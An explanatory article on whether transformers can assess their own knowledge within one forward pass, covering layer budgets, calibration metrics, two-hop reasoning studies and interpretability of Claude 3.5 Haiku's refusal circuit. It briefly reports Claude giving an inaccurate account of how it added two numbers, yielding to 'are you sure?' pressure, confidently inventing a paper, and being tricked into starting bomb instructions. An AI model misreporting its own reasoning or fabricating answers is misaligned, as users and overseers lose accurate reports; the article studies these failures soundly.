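# Can a transformer judge its knowledge before it finishes the answer? Computational budget and the timing of self-assessment

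## The question, and how a transformer spends its steps

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Most, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers, neural networks that pass every piece of text through a fixed stack of processing layers. They answer questions fluently whether or not the answer is right, and researchers call the fluent wrong answers hallucinations. One way to limit the harm is self-assessment, in which the model estimates its chance of being right and, when the estimate is low, either flags the answer as uncertain or declines to answer (abstention).

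Self-assessment takes computation, just as answering does. A transformer runs through a limited number of layers before it produces the first word of its reply, and if finding the answer uses most of them, few remain for judging it. Some researchers have therefore suggested that a model might have to give up some ability to become a better judge of its own answers. Whether that's so depends a good deal on when the model estimates its chance of being right. It can do this from the question alone, while it is writing the answer, after the answer is written, or after a long stretch of written reasoning.

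### From question to first word

A model reads text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and writes one token at a time. In his 2025 lecture to Stanford's CS25 course on transformers, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Joshua Batson illustrates this with a chatbot's greeting. Given "How", the network outputs "can"; given "How can", it outputs "I"; and so on until the text reads "How can I assist you". The model writes answers of any length this way.

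In each turn of the cycle, the network first converts each token into a list of numbers, or vector. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, each with two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "capital" can include information from an earlier "Texas". A small feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. Each part adds its result to the vector it received, so later layers can still use what earlier layers computed. The vector at a given token and layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the network turns the last token's hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The program then picks the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities.

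The chosen token then joins the end of the text, and a new forward pass begins at the bottom layer. This return trip matters more than it might seem to. Suppose that a model with 40 layers settles on "Austin" at layer 35. Nothing in that pass sends the result back down to layer 1, so whatever makes use of it has to fit into the five layers above. Once the model has written "Austin", the word enters the next pass as input, and all 40 layers can work with it. (Later passes can also look back, through attention, at hidden states over earlier tokens, but only level by level. Layer 36 of the new pass can read what layer 35 of the old one worked out; layer 2 can't.)

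A transformer can do a lot of computation in one pass, but only a limited number of steps in sequence. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that a model performs billions of computations for every word it writes. Most of them run in parallel. A model's depth, or number of layers, sets how many steps can follow one another within a pass, while its width sets how much it can compute at once in a single layer.

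Batson illustrates the difference with the example of adding 100 numbers. Adding them one after another would take a transformer about 100 layers. It could instead add them in pairs in one layer, add the resulting sums in pairs in the next, and so on, reaching the total in seven layers. This works because the additions within each layer don't depend on each other's results.

He and his colleagues found the same pattern in how Claude, Anthropic's model, adds 36 and 59. One path inside the network works out the last digit of the sum while another estimates its rough size, and together they give 95. When a user asks how it got the answer, the model describes the standard school method of carrying the one, which it didn't use. A model's later account of a forward pass is therefore not a direct record of the computation in that pass.

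A transformer can check an answer only after computing it, so the check competes for the final layers, and extra width doesn't help. A cruder check can run earlier, while the network retrieves the fact, by detecting whether a name in the question is familiar. But a familiar name doesn't show that a particular fact about it is right.

### Batson's conjecture

Batson raised the problem while explaining how Claude declines questions about people it has no information on. The lecture presents a paper of the same title by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), who traced the circuit responsible. Batson said the network may take a while to come up with an answer, but if it is going to refuse, it has to commit to that at some point, and the two processes run in parallel. On a hard question, the model may have to decide whether to refuse before it has got as far as it could towards an answer. It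 therefore "can't fully self-reflect on the answer before saying it".

(That wording comes from a transcript made by Whisper, a speech-recognition program. ChatGPT appears in it as "Chachi Biki", so it is safer for the gist than for the exact phrase.)

Batson gave an example of what changes once the answer is in writing. A user asked Claude for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at Stanford, and Claude named a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When the user asked whether it was sure, Claude backed down. Batson's explanation is that both the person and the paper are in the input by then, so the network can start comparing them in its early layers. That is plausible, but the anecdote is weak evidence on its own. "Are you sure?" also hints that something is wrong, and a model that yields to such hints would take back right answers too. A proper test would count how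 often the model takes back wrong answers and how often it takes back right ones.

Near the end of the lecture, Batson speculated about remedies, warning that he didn't know the answer. Developers could train models to be better calibrated, so that their confidence matches how often they are right. They could also let a model write out its reasoning before it answers, which gives it a chance to check things. He thinks models are much better at this kind of reflection than at anything they must do within one pass. A recurrent model might loop through its layers a few more times to check an answer, ideally continuing until it reached some level of confidence and giving up if it never did.

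Batson also suggested that one could perhaps build a model that doesn't hallucinate but is "dumber" because it uses much more of its capacity to check itself during the forward pass. People might accept that trade-off if models become smart enough.

He offered no measurement for this, and "dumber" could describe different losses. If a decent check needs eight layers of the 40-layer model, the answer must be ready by layer 32. The model can still answer and check questions it could settle by layer 20, but those that needed 35 layers now come out wrong, unanswered or unchecked. On this account, the model does worse only on questions that need a long chain of steps. But checking might also use up width, because the machinery for self-monitoring takes room that could have held facts. The losses could then appear on any question, including obscure ones that need only one step.

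A model's score can also drop after calibration training because the model refuses more often, and some of the answers it withholds would have been correct. This drop is unrelated to capacity. The model still has the knowledge and would give those answers if its threshold for answering were lower.

AIWorldVision's *Interpretability* does not separate these possibilities. It summarises an August 2025 panel discussion between Batson and his Anthropic colleagues Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey. It lists several downsides of better calibration, including more conservative behaviour, lower raw performance on easy tasks, and internal capacity used for self-monitoring instead of producing text. Lower performance on easy tasks is roughly the opposite of what a shortage of layers would predict. Excess caution would explain it better, but a second-hand summary is weak evidence of what the panel meant.

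The same summary also suggests a rival explanation. In its description, one subsystem produces answers, another estimates whether the model has the answer, and the two don't always communicate well. If poor communication is the main problem, the model may have enough layers and the fault may lie in its training. Developers could then improve the connection with little or no loss of ability. Batson's trade-off applies only if the model was already using the relevant capacity well.

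How much the timing matters also depends on the form of the reply. Batson's test question about the basketball player Michael Jordan asked for his sport in one word, so the first token had to be the answer. A reply that opens with "The capital of Texas is" delays the answer by several passes. Those extra words mostly add width, since they carry nothing of the answer back to the bottom layer, but they do give the network more positions at which to compute before it must state the fact.

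A pass can also prepare for more than the next token. The researchers found that when Claude writes a rhyming couplet, the network represents a candidate rhyme word, such as "rabbit", at the line break, before it has written any of the second line. Suppressing that representation changed how the line ended. If a network can prepare a word that far in advance, it might also assess the word in advance. The architecture allows this as long as the candidate forms early enough for later layers to assess it.

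### Confidence before and after the answer

Testing any of this requires some care about what the model is estimating. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, a training method from the research group Cohere Labs, separate two quantities that people tend to lump together as "confidence". In the terms used from here on, they are:

- Pre-answer confidence: P(correct | question), the chance that the model will get this question right, before any particular answer exists.
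- Post-answer confidence: P(correct | question, answer), the chance that one particular written answer is right. Where a model has reasoned in writing first, the estimate can take that text into account too.

Suppose that users ask a model many times for the capital of Australia, and it writes "Canberra" in 60% of its replies and "Sydney" in the other 40%. The best possible pre-answer confidence is 0.6, and it is 0.6 whichever city comes next. A perfect post-answer judge would give Canberra 1 and Sydney 0. The earlier figure is the average of the later ones, weighted by how often the model gives each answer:

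P(correct | question) = Σ P(answer | question) × P(correct | question, answer)

which here is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

If post-answer confidence does better than pre-answer confidence in an experiment, part of its lead may come from information about which city was sampled. No amount of computation beforehand could have supplied that information, because the random draw hadn't happened yet.

If the program always picks the most likely token, the question determines the answer, and the two probabilities are equal for a judge with unlimited computing power. Any remaining gap comes from limits on computation. Before writing, the model has to work out its answer in order to judge it, whereas afterwards it can read the answer. Batson's argument is about this gap. His trade-off concerns a same-pass check, in which the model assesses the answer during the forward pass that produces its first token.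 The answer may exist in the hidden states for only the last few layers of that pass.

### What counts as a good estimate

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right: of all the answers to which it gives 70%, 70% should be correct. The usual measure of the shortfall is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the difference in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages those differences, with each bin weighted by its size:

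ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

Discrimination is a separate property: how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so halving all of them would not change it.

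The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better.

These measures can differ widely. In an invented example, three versions of a model give the same answers to 100 questions, 60 of them right, and differ only in the confidence they attach to each answer.

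| Version | Confidence it reports | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on all 100 questions | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| B | 90% on 50 questions (45 right), 30% on the other 50 (15 right) | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| C | the same two groups as B, but 99% and 70% | 0.245 | 0.81 | 0.23 |

Version A has no calibration error, since 60% of its answers are right, but a user can't tell from it which answers those are. The network can get this result by always giving the model's overall accuracy, without using the question. Finlay and colleagues warn about this case, so they report AUROC and the Brier score alongside ECE.

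Version B is just as well calibrated, with 45 of 50 answers right at 90% confidence and 15 of 50 right at 30%. To calculate its AUROC, we pair each of the 60 right answers with each of the 40 wrong ones, which gives 2,400 pairs. In 45 × 35 = 1,575 of them, the right answer has 90% and the wrong one 30%. Another 750 pairs are ties (45 × 5 at 90% and 15 × 35 at 30%) and count for half, or 375. The AUROC is therefore 1,950 out of 2,400, or 0.81. For a calibrated model, the Brier score equals the average of p × (1 − p), where p is the stated confidence. That is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for A, and the average of 0.09 and 0.21, or 0.15, for B.

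Version C is far too confident, and its Brier score is hardly better than A's. Yet it sorts the questions exactly as B does, so anyone with enough marked answers could turn it into B without changing the network, by reading its 99% as 90% and its 70% as 30%. Relabelling can't fix A, because A gives every question the same number. A model can therefore be calibrated without telling right answers from wrong ones. Telling them apart is harder, because something in the network has to differ between the two.

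The difference affects the score once wrong answers are penalized. In *selective question answering*, a model may decline to answer. *Is That Your Final Answer?* (2025) explains that the rule for declining has to weigh the confidence in a candidate answer against how much risk the user will tolerate and how many questions they want answered. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses two, and a refusal scores zero. Answering then raises the expected score only when confidence is above two thirds. Version A, which rates every answer at 60%, should refuse everything and scores zero. Version B has the same underlying answers, but it answers the 50 questions it rates at 90% and scores 45 − 10 = 35 points.

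Besides refusing to answer, a system can respond to a low number by working longer on the question. *Is That Your Final Answer?* deals with systems that can use more computation on a question while answering it, and must repeatedly choose between giving up and searching further. B's 30% identifies 50 questions where extra computation might help. With A's flat 60%, such a system would have to spread that computation over all 100.

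## What a fixed number of layers rules out, and the case of two-hop questions

Batson's conjecture rests on a sum that is easy to write down. Suppose that the answer to a question is ready in the hidden states at layer a. A check that reads this answer takes another c layers. Turning the verdict into output, for instance by raising the score of "I" (as in "I don't know") above that of "Austin", takes r more. A model with L layers then has room for a same-pass check only if

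a + c + r ≤ L

In a hypothetical model with L = 40 layers, the answer is ready at layer a = 34 and output takes r = 3 layers, which leaves three layers for checking. A check that takes c = 8 layers would finish at layer 42, and its result would reach the output at layer 45, five layers too late. For the check to fit, the answer would have to be ready by layer 29.

A check that reads only the question avoids this problem because it doesn't have to wait for layer 34. It can start near the bottom of the network and finish by layer 20, say, in parallel with the search for the answer. The two compete for space in the same hidden states, but neither delays the other. A check on the written answer is easier still. It has all 40 layers of the next pass, and c + r is only 11, so even a check four times as long would fit.

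The sum overstates the constraint on real networks. An answer seldom forms at a single layer. A network may lean towards "Austin" at layer 20 and settle on it at layer 34, and a check could start on the early version, though later layers might drop that candidate. The sum also applies only if the verdict has to affect the first token. A model that writes "Austin, though I'm not certain" doesn't need the verdict until a few passes later, so the limit matters most when a reply must open with either the answer or a refusal. The limit also varies by question because a does, so the same model may have plenty of layers left for the check on one question and none on another.

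### What the theorems prove about depth

The number of layers needed depends on how much of the work can run in parallel. Batson's 100 numbers took seven layers when the network added them in pairs. Each doubling of the count adds only one more layer, so a million numbers take twenty.

Chained lookups are harder to shorten. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a network has to find the state before it can look up the capital, unless it has a table that maps cities directly to state capitals. It would have to store that table during training or compute it for every city at once, so it would need fewer layers but much more memory or width.

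William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made the general limit precise in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) by proving that transformers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed as the input gets longer and their number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input's length. Each gate can take any number of inputs and test, for example, whether more than half of them are on.

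The proof assumes *log precision*, meaning that the number of bits used to store each value grows with the logarithm of the input's length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to levels of precision far beyond what anyone could use in practice, which makes it less likely that rounding causes the limit. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to the transformer's parallel design, which makes it practical to train at a massive scale. They expect any architecture trained at that scale to face similar restrictions.

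One problem that probably lies outside TC⁰ is working out where each of five cups ends up after a long list of swaps. Computer scientists believe, but haven't proved, that no circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can solve this for lists of every length. Circuits can solve it if their depth grows slowly with the length of the list. They can merge neighbouring swaps into single rearrangements, merge those in pairs, and so on, which takes about ten rounds for a thousand swaps. A model can also solve it by writing down the position of the cups after every swap, because each line goes back in at the bottom layer and the number of sequential steps is no longer limited to L.

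Two other results concern *function composition*, the general form of the chained lookup. An example is finding where a person's mother was born, given one list of people and their mothers and another of people and their birthplaces. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that a single layer can't do this reliably. It also shows that when the task chains many such steps, the written reasoning has to grow at least as fast as the square root of the problem's size.

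*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) sets up a version of the task for L layers. The prompt contains a series of tables, and the result of each lookup, together with part of the query, selects the entry in the next table. The last table needed comes first in the prompt, which makes the task hard because a token can attend only to earlier tokens. When the network processes that table, it doesn't yet have the information that determines which entry to select.

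None of this settles whether a 40-layer model can look up a fact and check it. The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, and the sizes involved are enormous. The one-layer result holds only when the lists have more entries than the layer has parameters, and even then it shows only that the layer will sometimes be wrong. In the multi-layer paper, the tables run to more than K entries, with a token for each, where

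K = (HdpL)⁸ × 8^(2L²)

and H, d and p describe the model's width and numerical precision. For L = 40, the second factor alone is a number with about 2,890 digits. No real prompt comes anywhere near that.

Ordinary questions also differ from the composition tasks, where the prompt supplies the facts and the model can't have learned them in training. To answer a question about Texas, a model uses facts stored in its weights, and if "Dallas" and "Austin" often appeared together in training, it may have stored the combined fact as well. A question with two lookups needs only two steps in sequence, and no theorem shows that this is impossible for a 40-layer network. If a model gets such a question wrong, the cause is how training arranged its layers.

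The theory clarifies what extra tokens can do when they have no content. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) had transformers produce a row of dots in place of written reasoning. With the dots, the models solved two hard algorithmic tasks that they couldn't solve when they answered immediately, although learning to use the dots was difficult. Like the opening words of a long reply, the dots add width rather than depth. They can't raise *L*, but they may lower *a* if the network can spread the search for the answer over more positions.

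### Two-hop questions

A *two-hop question*, which takes two chained lookups to answer, is a useful stand-in for answering and then checking the answer. In both cases the network needs the result of the first step before it can start the second, and both steps have to fit into one pass. Researchers have studied two-hop questions far more closely than checks made in the same pass as the answer.

The Dallas question is one of Batson's examples. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude answers Austin, and his team wanted to know whether it used Texas as an intermediate step. They found internal features (patterns of activity that they could label) that stood for Texas. When they replaced these with the features for California, taken from another prompt, the model answered Sacramento. When they used the features for the Byzantine Empire, it answered Constantinople. So the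 model did use the intermediate step. But Batson also said that the ungrammatical "the capital of Dallas is" gets the answer Austin too, which suggests that the model also has a direct link between the two cities.

Such direct links can make a model look better at chaining facts than it is. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of a question asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could guess the answer, the United States, just because her name so often appears near that country's. The researchers therefore left out questions where the answer and the name in the question might have appeared together in the training text.

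In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tried to find the layers at which each step takes place. They used Wikidata, a public database of facts, to build 82,020 questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to find John Lennon, the *bridge entity*, before it can find Yoko Ono. To rule out shortcuts, they dropped any question that a model could still answer when a part such as "Imagine" or "the performer of" was removed. For each of six openly available models, they compared questions that the model got right with questions that it got wrong even though it could answer both halves separately.

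To read a hidden state, the researchers copied it into a second prompt that leads the model to describe whatever is at a certain position, then read the description. They also recorded the first layer at which the update from a feed-forward network ranked the model's eventual output above every other token. The table gives the average layer for questions that the models answered correctly. Its last column covers the failures, using a test described below.

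| Model | Layers | Bridge entity first readable | Answer first readable | Answer first ranked top by a feed-forward update | Failures repaired by back-patching at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 25.2 | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 33.1 | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 27.8 | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 68.0 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 20.5 | 56% |
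| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 22.4 | 62% |

In every model the bridge entity comes before the answer, as one would expect if the second lookup depends on the first. The number of layers left for a check depends on which column we use for *a*. Between 16 and 49 layers remain after the answer is first readable, but only 4 to 14 remain after a feed-forward update first ranks it top. The invented check above needs 11 layers, including output, so it would fit into all six models on the first count and three on the second.

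The first count is probably too generous. A copied hidden state passes through further layers as the model processes the second prompt, and these could finish work that the original pass had only begun. The averages also leave out the cases where the method found nothing. The researchers could read the bridge entity at the end of the first hop for only 46% to 75% of correctly answered questions.

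Biran and colleagues suspected that the failures happened because the first step finished too late, but their timing evidence is mixed. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared later on failed questions than on successful ones (for example, layer 11.9 against 8.9 in LLaMA 3 8B), but in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B it appeared slightly earlier.

They tested the idea more directly with *back-patching*. They recorded a hidden state at a late layer, ran the same question again, and inserted the recorded state at an earlier layer, so the network had more layers left to process it. This produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the token.

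That range shows what is possible in principle, since the researchers counted a question as repaired if any pair of layers worked. A 40-layer model has 780 such pairs, and telling which ones succeeded requires knowing the right answer. They also report that the questions a model had already got right all stayed right, but they counted a question as staying right if even one pair left the answer correct. A stricter test would choose one pair in advance and count both the repairs and the damage. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching isn't yet a practical way to answer questions.

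Back-patching's success is hard to interpret because the method gives the network both more layers to work with and access to facts that only the lower layers hold. Batson raised the second possibility when a student at his lecture asked whether models store the same operation at several depths. A model that can do A and can do B may still be unable to do A and then B because, in his words, "A is after B in its head". To chain facts freely, a network needs copies of the same knowledge at several layers, and his team did find repeated copies of some facts, such as the link between Copenhagen and Denmark.

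An experiment with invented facts also suggests that storage matters. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) took finished models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, and fine-tuned them (trained them further) on these facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was ordinary knowledge. Both tasks take two lookups, so a shortage of layers can't explain the difference on its own. Perhaps a fact that appears thousands of times in training is stored at many depths, while one learned in brief fine-tuning isn't.

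The same would apply to checking. To detect that Karpathy didn't write a certain paper, a network needs to look up who did, which it can do only in layers after the one where the paper's title emerges. Even if eight layers remain, the check could fail because those layers don't hold the relevant fact.

### Newer models do more in one pass

Newer models than those Biran and colleagues studied can do considerably more without written reasoning. In late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on fairly easy competition maths and made it answer immediately. It got 45% right. The score rose to 51% when he put filler text, such as numbers counting up, between the problem and the answer. Repeating the problem several times had a similar effect.

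According to *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, earlier work had found that models released before 2024 couldn't use filler in this way. So large models now pick up in ordinary training an ability that Pfau and colleagues had some difficulty teaching their transformers. A reader's comment on the Redwood Research blog explains that the position of the filler matters because tokens can attend to earlier tokens but not later ones. The network can therefore work on the problem at filler tokens that follow it, but filler at the start of the prompt would be useless.

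Filler also helps with chained facts. One test question is which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died (he was 86, so it is radon). With filler, Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answers 60% of such two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions, compared with 46% and 18% without it. The older GPT-4 gets about 10% and 4% right at best. On four-hop questions, all of these models do about as well as chance.

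This drop is steeper than independent errors would produce. If every link had the same chance of success, 60% accuracy on two hops would imply about 77% per link, 46% on three hops and 36% on four. The collapse at four hops looks more like the network running out of layers, although the longer questions also use somewhat different facts.

Questions that need the same facts side by side are much easier. Asked to add two facts, such as the atomic number of an element and the age at which someone died, Gemini 3 Pro is right 89% of the time with filler. It can look up both facts at once and then add them. If the question goes on to ask which element has that sum as its atomic number, the score drops to 36%. One more lookup at the end of the chain costs the model more than half of its right answers. (Gemini's figures are less certain than the others, because users can't switch its reasoning off.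 The test counted a reply as wrong if it came with any visible reasoning.)

That last result is discouraging for a same-pass check, because a check is also one more step at the end. But models can do more and more in one pass. Redwood Research estimates that Opus 4.5, answering without written reasoning, can solve half of the maths problems that would take a typical entrant in a high-school competition 3.5 minutes, and that this time has doubled every nine months. Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times, so the trend is probably more reliable than the 3.5-minute figure. Either more layers or better use of the same number could explain the growth.

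### Do models use all their layers?

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) give a reason to doubt that layers are scarce. Working mainly with Llama 3.1 70B and maths problems, they skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the contribution of every later layer changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later layers' contributions a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them little and had almost no effect on later tokens.

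However, skipping a late layer affected the model's prediction of the next token about as much as skipping an early one. To see what the late layers did, the researchers used a *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to a hidden state partway up, as though the network ended there. These intermediate predictions moved quickly towards the final one from about the middle of the network onwards. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the network makes many small and largely independent adjustments to the probabilities of the next token, and so to the model's confidence in it.

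If a model has its answer by the middle layers and uses the rest for adjustments, the fixed number of layers may not limit self-assessment at all. An 80-layer network would have 40 layers left for checking and output, so the loss of ability that Batson imagined might be small. Csordás and colleagues cite other work that suggests the same for factual knowledge. Researchers removed half of a model's layers with little effect on its score in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, although its maths got worse.

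The amount of slack depends heavily on how it is measured. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, applied three measures to the Qwen-2.5 family, each meant to find the layer where computing gives way to refining. The first identifies where layers stop erasing what is already in the hidden state and begin to strengthen it. The other two use the logit lens to identify where the early prediction gets close to the final one. For the 48-layer base 14B model on a test of common sense, the three measures leave 20, 7 and 2 layers after the changeover. Our invented check would fit only under the first. Hu and colleagues say that the logit-lens measures are somewhat unstable, and the cut-offs (a top-five overlap of 0.3, for example) are a matter of choice.

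Both groups also asked whether models use more layers on harder problems, and neither found that they do. Csordás and colleagues compared maths problems of different difficulty, and questions with different numbers of hops, using 20 examples at each level. Hu and colleagues compared common-sense questions, school maths and problems from a high-school competition. Hu and colleagues also found that models trained to reason at length use no more of their layers than the models they were trained from, so the benefit of that training seems to come from the longer text.

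These results fit poorly with the conjecture that hard questions leave fewer layers for checking. The maths results are only weak evidence against it, because most words in a long solution follow easily from the ones before, even when the problem is hard. The result on hops is stronger evidence, though it rests on few examples. It may be compatible with the two-hop failures if networks carry out each step at fixed layers. A model whose second lookup came too late would then get the answer wrong instead of continuing the work in later layers. The limit would still be real, but it would come from what the network learned and could be well below what its depth allows.

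A deeper model might still follow that schedule. When Csordás and colleagues matched the layers of a small Qwen model to those of a larger one, layers at the same relative depth corresponded best, so the larger model seemed to spread the same computation over more layers. If that holds generally, doubling L would roughly double a, and a check that also took twice as many layers would fit no better than before.

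Training might change the schedule, but late training probably won't. Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on maths problems, and these models used more depth for the later steps of a calculation, especially a design that reuses the same layers. A Llama model they fine-tuned mostly kept its old pattern. Developers who want late layers to check answers may therefore have to build that into the original training, since calibration training usually starts from a model that already has an established pattern.

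## Claude 3.5 Haiku: deciding to answer before the fact is recalled

The refusals that led Batson to his conjecture came from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Whether Haiku answers or declines depends largely on whether the name in the question is familiar. Familiarity is an early proxy for knowledge, and it fails when the model has learned the name but not the fact.

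### Tracing the circuit

A single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so researchers can't find a circuit just by examining neurons. Batson and his colleagues trained a *replacement model*, which approximates Haiku's feed-forward networks using 30 million features. Only a few hundred features are active at any token, and researchers can often label them by looking at the texts that activate them.

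To explain a word of output, the team finds the features that raised the word's score, then the earlier features that activated those, and so on back to the question. They remove the weak links and group similar features by hand. The result is an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how features influence one another to produce that word.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku itself. The team tests it by strengthening or suppressing a group of features in Haiku and checking whether the reply changes as the graph predicts.

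### Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin

The researchers made up the name Michael Batkin. When they gave Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the chat format, it continued with "Pickleball", a reasonable guess about how such a text would go on. When they asked the same thing as a user's question and told Haiku to answer in one word, it apologised and wrote that it couldn't find a definitive record of him.

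The difference comes from fine-tuning, which trains the model to avoid such guesses when it replies as an assistant. The circuit behind the apology works roughly as follows:

1. Features related to sports raise the scores of words that name a sport.
2. At the same time, features that are active in any chat with an assistant activate a group labelled "can't answer". This group pushes the reply towards "I apologize". It does so whatever the question, so declining is the default.
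3. The pieces of the name, together with a general feature for first names, activate "unknown name" features, which strengthen "can't answer". This also seems to happen by default for any name.
4. If the name is Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate others labelled "known entity" and "known answer". These suppress both "unknown name" and "can't answer", and "Basketball" comes out on top.

For Batkin, the fourth step doesn't happen, so the default stays in place. The network therefore declines unless it detects a familiar name, and it doesn't need to detect that it lacks an answer. Despite their label, the "known answer" features get their input from features for Jordan, the person, so they can become active whether or not the network has retrieved his sport.

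The researchers changed the features in both directions, and also tried questions about academic papers:

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | Strengthen "known answer" | Haiku names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Suppress "known answer" | Haiku sometimes replies with a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
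| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Strengthen "unknown name" | Haiku still doesn't refuse |
| Name a paper by Josh Batson | Strengthen "known answer" | Haiku stops declining and makes something up |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | Suppress "known answer" | With enough suppression, Haiku refuses |

Most of these results fit the graph, but the third doesn't. If "unknown name" features cause refusals, strengthening them should have produced a refusal. The team also had to change features by much more than their normal activity to get interesting effects, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

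The researchers chose their published examples from the successes. The method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though Batson said in his lecture that they could see some non-trivial part of the process in about 40%. The circuit is good evidence of one way Haiku decides whether to answer, but not of how often it decides that way.

### The paper Karpathy didn't write

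The unmodified Haiku model responded that it couldn't confidently name a paper by Josh Batson. When the researchers asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write.

Some of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan question were active here too, though more weakly. They partly suppressed the default refusal, even though Haiku had no correct paper to offer. Suppressing those features brought the refusal back (last row of the table), which supports this explanation.

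Once Haiku was going to answer, the title was a natural guess, since Karpathy is known for work on deep learning. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) finds similar errors in a task where models choose between two scientists. The paper attributes them to associations between a person and, say, an institution or field, which can override the detail that should settle the question. The models didn't simply favour the more famous name. One Claude configuration erred on 17% of questions when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, and on 34% otherwise. These results show which wrong answer a model is likely to give, whereas the Haiku circuit concerns whether it answers at all.

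Haiku's reply about Karpathy begins "One notable paper by Andrej Karpathy is", so it was committed to answering at "One", several tokens before the title. A shortage of layers could explain why it hadn't checked a title by then. But each of the following words came from a new forward pass through all the layers, and Haiku still continued with the answer.

A separate case may explain why Haiku went on to name a title. The researchers tricked Haiku into starting to give instructions for a bomb, and it refused only after finishing its sentence. Anthropic attributes the delay partly to features that favour grammatical and consistent text. The team didn't test whether something similar happened with the Karpathy question.

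Haiku withdrew the claim when the user asked whether it was sure. Batson's interpretation is that the network could by then compare the name and the title from its early layers onwards, but he didn't present an attribution graph for the second reply.

Emmanuel Ameisen, who worked on the same research, compares the failure to having a name on the tip of one's tongue. In O'Reilly's podcast interview *Emmanuel Ameisen on LLM Interpretability*, he says that if someone asked him about an actor in a film, he might be sure he knew the name but be unable to recall it, and he would say so. A model in the same position just keeps talking. He thinks the problem is that models "don't catch themselves sometimes early enough", not that their sense of knowing is separate from recall, since that is true of people too.

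On this view, Haiku needs another chance to decline after recall has failed. That chance could come in the upper layers of the first pass, or a few words later if it had been trained to stop mid-answer.

### Familiarity features in open models

There is also evidence for such a circuit from outside Anthropic. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024) found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights are public. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

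They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that splits hidden states into features much as Anthropic's replacement model does, to examine the hidden state over the last token of each name. One feature was active almost only on known entities and another almost only on unknown ones, across all four types. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, the "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men", and the "known" feature was active on the correct names.

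Ferrando and colleagues asked models 100 questions about unknown entities and measured how often they refused to answer. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every time, while strengthening the "known" feature lowered refusals only slightly. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers altered the weights so that no part of the network could add to the "unknown" feature. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama.

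The same features also affect recall. In Gemma 2 2B, the "known" and "unknown" features are in layers 13 and 15. Two of the attention components that retrieve facts about the entity are in layers 18 and 20. These components attend more to known names than to unknown ones, and strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced this attention even when the name was well known. So the network detects whether a name is familiar before it retrieves the fact, and this may partly determine how much it retrieves.

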